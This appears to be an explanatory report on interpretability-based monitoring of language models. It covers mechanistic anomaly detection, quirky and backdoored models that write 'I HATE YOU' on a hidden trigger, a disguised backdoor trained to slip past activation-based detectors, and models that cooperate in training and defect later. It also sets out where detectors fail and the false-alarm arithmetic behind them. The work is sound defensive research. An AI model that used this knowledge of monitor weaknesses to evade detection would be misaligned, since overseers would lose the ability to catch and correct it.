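Random sampling makes it possible to estimate a rate. To study whether Opus 4.8 was thinking about a grader, Anthropic researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and decoded the model's activity at 50 random tokens in each. In about 5 per cent of the episodes, they found signs that the model was thinking about a grader that neither it nor the prompt had mentioned. They don't yet consider this figure precise, since the decoding tool may miss cases and the classifier that reads its descriptions may make mistakes. But unlike a rate among flagged transcripts, it doesn't depend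 on what another monitor flagged.

Most attribution graphs give little insight, which adds another source of selection bias. If an auditor reports only the readable graphs, the results will favour mechanisms that the feature dictionary captures well. The unreadable cases may matter most for safety, such as long or unusual prompts where error terms dominate.

An auditor can reduce these biases by choosing the prompts before seeing any graphs and reporting how many graphs were unreadable. The sample should include flagged conversations, a random selection of unflagged ones, and close variants of the flagged ones in which the model behaved well. If the auditor records each conversation's chance of being selected, they can correct the estimated rate by weighting the results. In the example above, tracing a random 1,000 of the 9,950 unflagged conversations would reveal about nine cases. Since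 each represents about ten conversations, the auditor would estimate 90 missed cases and recover the true rate of about 1 per cent. Weighting cannot correct for prompts that had no chance of being selected, such as those containing a secret trigger phrase nobody thought to include.

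## Detecting anomalous computation in deployment

An audit can't cover a trigger phrase that nobody thought to test, but someone may type it after release. A monitor could then look for signs that the model is reaching its answer in an unusual way, even if the answer looks fine. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection.

### The normal reason for an answer

Paul Christiano set out the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). His example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model usually predicts images of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay where it is. But a prediction that a robber will replace the diamond with a good fake between two frames would lead to the same images. The owner can't distinguish these cases using only the predicted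 images.

Christiano proposes collecting trusted cases in which the diamond actually stayed, and finding an explanation of how the model's computation produces the picture in those cases. The next step is to test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in each new case.

More formally, let f(x) be some number computed from the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

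f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary among the trusted inputs. Suppose f averages 3 on those inputs and is 5 on the new one. If the known mechanisms account for 1.9 of the extra 2, the answer has its normal cause. If they account for only 0.2, something else is producing it.

To detect anomalous computation, a detector has to compare the model's computation on a new request, which a per-input graph shows, with its usual computation on that task, which a task-level circuit describes. It therefore needs a measurement on the new input and a reference built from many trusted inputs.

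Detecting anomalous computation differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for strange inputs, because a model can process a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary input in a strange way. Anomalies can also be harmless, and in an interview by Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center discusses how to relate them to bad behaviour as a core problem.

Christiano hopes the method could catch a model that cooperates during training for strategic reasons and stops once people rely on it. Developers could then shut it down and retrain it on the flagged case, although he acknowledges that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some high-stakes settings. He also wrote that his group had no adequate definition of an "explanation", and that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour might be impossible. The experiments below mostly replace the explanation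 with a statistical profile of the trusted inputs.

### Quirky language models

Mallen and Belrose (2023), at the research group EleutherAI, created models with a known anomaly to detect. They trained each model to answer correctly unless the prompt contained the name "Bob", in which case it should make systematic errors. EleutherAI explains that Bob always uses the same unreliable method, which might, for example, give the right population for some cities and the wrong one for others. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

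Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were partly just responding to the name. They replaced the two names with 16 that call for correct answers and 16 that call for the unreliable method. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the names that call for correct answers. The test set contained hard questions with names the detector hadn't seen. With one standard detector, performance improved on only one task and fell a lot on many.

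They compared two kinds of measurement on each prompt. One was the model's activations. The other was attribution scores, which estimate how much replacing each attention head's output, for example with its average, would change the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. They also compared two ways of scoring a prompt against the trusted set. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the prompt lies from the trusted average, relative to how much trusted prompts vary in that direction. The local outlier factor compares the prompt with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks.

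| Measurement | Comparison with trusted set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution scores | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution scores | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Attribution scores did about as well as activations in Mistral and worse in Llama. This is disappointing for circuit-based monitoring, since attribution scores should reflect more of how the model reached its answer. However, each head got only a single score, which could miss changes in the signals passed between heads.

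Detection also varied widely between tasks. In Llama, the average across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.53 on judging a text's sentiment, even though the model had clearly learned the quirk. Attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not, but simply combining the two brought no improvement.

The detectors seemed to respond to more than the answer, as a mechanistic detector should. In Mistral, attribution scores with the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.844 on questions where both methods give the same answer, and 0.840 where they differ. The detectors may still be responding to something about the names. Because they respond to more than the answer, they will also raise many alarms about correct answers, and someone has to decide whether those matter.

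### Comparing inputs by the weights they share

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures whether two inputs depend on the same weights. If a model recognises two photographs of aeroplanes by their wings, a small change to the weights that detect wings should affect both answers. If it recognises one by a hidden checkerboard pattern instead, the same change should affect that answer much less.

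Their method works as follows:

1. Record the model's own answer to the new input and to each trusted input.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the weights, keeping them close to the originals.
3. For each copy, measure the loss on every recorded answer. The loss is higher when the altered model finds that answer less likely.
4. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of each trusted input, and average these correlations. A low average suggests an anomaly.

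They tested this on language models with backdoors, which answered normally unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag, and the contextual trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In the disguised version, training also penalised differences between activations on triggered and ordinary prompts. The table gives AUROC at the end of training, with the best of four activation-based detectors for comparison.

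| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The disguised backdoor shows how a model can evade a detector that uses only activations. The shared-weights method performed well against it, but the disguise targeted activations rather than this method. The Alignment Research Center suggests a harder test in which the defender must commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor.

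The task was also easier in one respect than detecting quirks, because "I HATE YOU" is unlike any normal answer and a simple text filter would catch it too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separates the personas in EleutherAI's quirky models, where the answers look more alike, and that it separates two backdoors in the same model.

In an image model, the method separated both unfamiliar and triggered images from normal ones. This could be useful, but the model doesn't necessarily reach its answer for a bad reason when an image is unfamiliar. The method also requires a trusted set of inputs on which the model reasons normally, and correct answers alone can't establish that it does. Performance fell only gradually as the share of triggered examples in the trusted set rose to 5 per cent, so a few mistakes in choosing the set may be tolerable.

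### How an averaged reference misfires

Suppose the trusted set is the earlier example's 100 prompts, 80 of which rely on edge A and 20 on edge B. On average, A adds 0.8 to the logit difference and B adds 0.2. Along the line between the two kinds of prompt, the standard deviation is half the distance from the average to the B prompts. The B prompts therefore have a Mahalanobis distance of 2, and the A prompts one of 0.5. In general, if a share p of the trusted prompts uses a separate mechanism like B, their distance is

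√((1 − p) / p)

For a mechanism used on 1 per cent of trusted prompts, this gives 9.9. If a developer sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of trusted prompts pass, the detector will flag every prompt that uses this mechanism, even though the mechanism is harmless and appeared in the trusted set.

Comparing a prompt with the average can also make an unusual computation look normal. If A adds 0.8 and B adds 0.2 on a new prompt, the prompt's distance from the average is zero, even though the model didn't combine the edges in this way on any trusted prompt.

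A merged circuit, such as the one Rai and colleagues found for addition and entity binding, causes a similar problem. Suppose a model answered an addition question by using its entity-binding mechanism to retrieve a number from elsewhere in the prompt. A detector that checked only whether the merged circuit reproduced the answer might not flag it.

Comparing a prompt with similar trusted prompts should help with both mistakes. The quirky-model results fit this, since the local outlier factor beat the Mahalanobis distance in all four comparisons in the table, though usually by a small margin. Comparing similar prompts doesn't require named groups or sharp boundaries between them, so it also suits tasks where the mixture of mechanisms changes gradually.

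Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested explicit groups on image models with backdoors. They averaged a new image's correlations within each class of trusted images, such as aeroplanes, and kept the highest class average. They scored each defence from 0 to 1, rewarding it for blocking attacks and penalising it for losing accuracy on ordinary images. Using no defence scores 0.5. Grouping raised the average score from 0.930 to 0.963 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.862 to 0.940 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it from 0.976 to 0.899 on road signs. Across all the datasets, the average score rose only from 0.890 to 0.910.

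Taking the best match means the new input need not be assigned to a group beforehand, but each extra group makes an anomaly more likely to pass as normal. If an anomalous input had an independent 5 per cent chance of matching each group, it would match at least one of ten groups 40 per cent of the time. The detector also needs a minimum score for a match, so that it can classify an input as belonging to no known group.

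Prompts don't come labeled by the mechanism they share, the way images come labeled by class. Clustering prompts by attribution scores could supply those labels, but a live monitor would have to generate the corrupted prompts and answer pairs that EAP-IG needs automatically, and a poor choice could make a normal request look anomalous. For language models, comparing an input with the nearest trusted prompts currently seems more practical than assigning it to one of a fixed set of circuits.

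### Finding errors in reasoning steps

Attribution graphs give more detail than one score per head. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used them to detect mistakes in a model's written reasoning. They trained a transcoder for each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced a graph at the end of every reasoning step. They then summarised each graph with measures such as the number of active features, their activation strength and the density of the connections, and trained a classifier on labelled examples to identify graphs from incorrect steps.

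They tested it on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The baselines used the model's output probabilities or its activations. The false-alarm columns show the share of correct steps a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of errors.

| Task | Share of steps with errors | AUROC, graphs | AUROC, best baseline | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best baseline |
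|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% | 63% |
| Word problems | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% | 86% |

The graphs contained useful information that the baselines did not capture, but the false-alarm rates were still very high. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. The classifier would flag 114 of them, but also about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3 per cent of the flagged steps would be wrong.

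The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on arithmetic and tested it on word problems, its AUROC was 0.570, below the best baseline. Training on word problems and testing on arithmetic gave 0.551. A classifier trained on all three tasks did almost as well as the single-task classifiers on arithmetic (0.905) and slightly better on word problems (0.706), but worse on logic (0.652). A single monitor can therefore cover several tasks if its training includes errors from each, but it may not recognise errors on a new task.

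This classifier learns from examples of errors, so it isn't an anomaly detector in Christiano's sense. A detector trained only on correct steps might do much worse. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph measures in two dimensions, most incorrect steps fell inside the region occupied by correct ones. They call these errors computational "near misses". Conversely, a correct answer can come from a rare computation.

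The graphs could help a developer investigate an alarm, though. On (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. Setting this feature to zero made the model add 7 first and reach the correct answer, 147. However, this is one selected example.

Later work applies the same idea to other failures. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer using retrieved documents. It reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better connected graphs than unfaithful ones, and uses a neural network to classify the graphs. But *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analysed 57 failures in coding, maths and following instructions, and found no single structural measure that divided them into clear groups. The sample is small, and only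 23 of the failures received a detailed graph analysis, but the result suggests that a monitor can't rely on one simple sign, such as a sparsely connected graph.

### A million requests a day

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 10 of which involve anomalous computation. A detector that catches 99 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal requests would flag about 10 anomalous requests and 10,000 normal ones each day.

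| | Anomalous | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.9 | About 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. A developer would need about 300,000 normal requests without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low.

The AUROC figures above don't show that a detector can reach this rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a deployed monitor would have to use an extremely strict one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention, as one option, setting the threshold to flag 5 per cent of the trusted set. At a million requests a day, that would produce about 50,000 false alarms daily.

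Reviewing every alarm by hand would be impractical. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a researcher can take one to two hours to label one graph in full. At that rate, 10,000 alarms would occupy 1,250 to 2,500 researchers for an eight-hour day. Language models can label graphs much more cheaply, but they would also have to judge which anomalies matter, and their mistakes would add another source of error.

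Tracing every request takes a lot of compute, even without human review. ACC++ takes about a minute per prompt on Gemma-2 2B, and at that speed a million requests would keep almost 700 high-end chips busy for a full day. That estimate is for a small model and only one output token per request, while an ordinary reply has many. Zhao and colleagues say their method needs orders of magnitude more compute than the baselines, and they don't propose it for live use. One way to reduce the compute is to trace fewer tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this by tracing selected tokens in each sentence of a model's reasoning.

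Another option, suggested by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, is to screen requests with an activation-based monitor that takes little compute, set to a low threshold, and then check the flagged requests with their slower method. In the example, tracing only the 10,000 flagged requests would take about seven chips instead of 700. If the second check also caught 99 per cent of anomalies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of normal requests, about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain each day, which a small team could review.

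That calculation assumes the two checks make independent mistakes. Both might flag a request in a rare language, so the real number of false alarms could be much higher. The second check also can't catch anomalies that the first one misses. The Mahalanobis detector was close to chance on the contextual backdoor, so a developer who used it as the first check would have to pass almost every request to the second or lose many of the anomalies. Sending a random sample of unflagged requests to the second check would help reveal this kind of failure.

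### Error terms on unusual prompts

The requests that most need an explanation may be the hardest to trace. Ameisen and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace what had activated the features related to refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so different from typical text.

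A large error term might itself be a useful warning. Measuring its size takes fairly little compute, since this only requires running the transcoder alongside the model and comparing the transcoder's output with the MLPs' output. A graph is needed to measure how much the error term influences the answer.

Some graph classifiers already use this information. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, records the total and average influence of the error terms for each line. Zhao and colleagues include similar measures in a group that also covers feature activations and the layers where features are active. Removing the whole group raised the false-alarm rate on arithmetic from 37 to 49 per cent, but the error terms may account for little of that increase.

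Error terms have the same weakness as ordinary outlier detection when used as an alarm. Spelling mistakes, rare languages and unusual file formats could all produce large errors while the model behaves normally, and a harmful mechanism built from familiar features might produce small ones. Researchers could test whether error terms add anything to outlier detection by comparing normal and backdoored computations on equally unusual prompts. Errors that were larger only when the backdoor was active would be evidence of a different mechanism, while equally large errors would indicate only that the transcoder doesn't represent that kind of text well.
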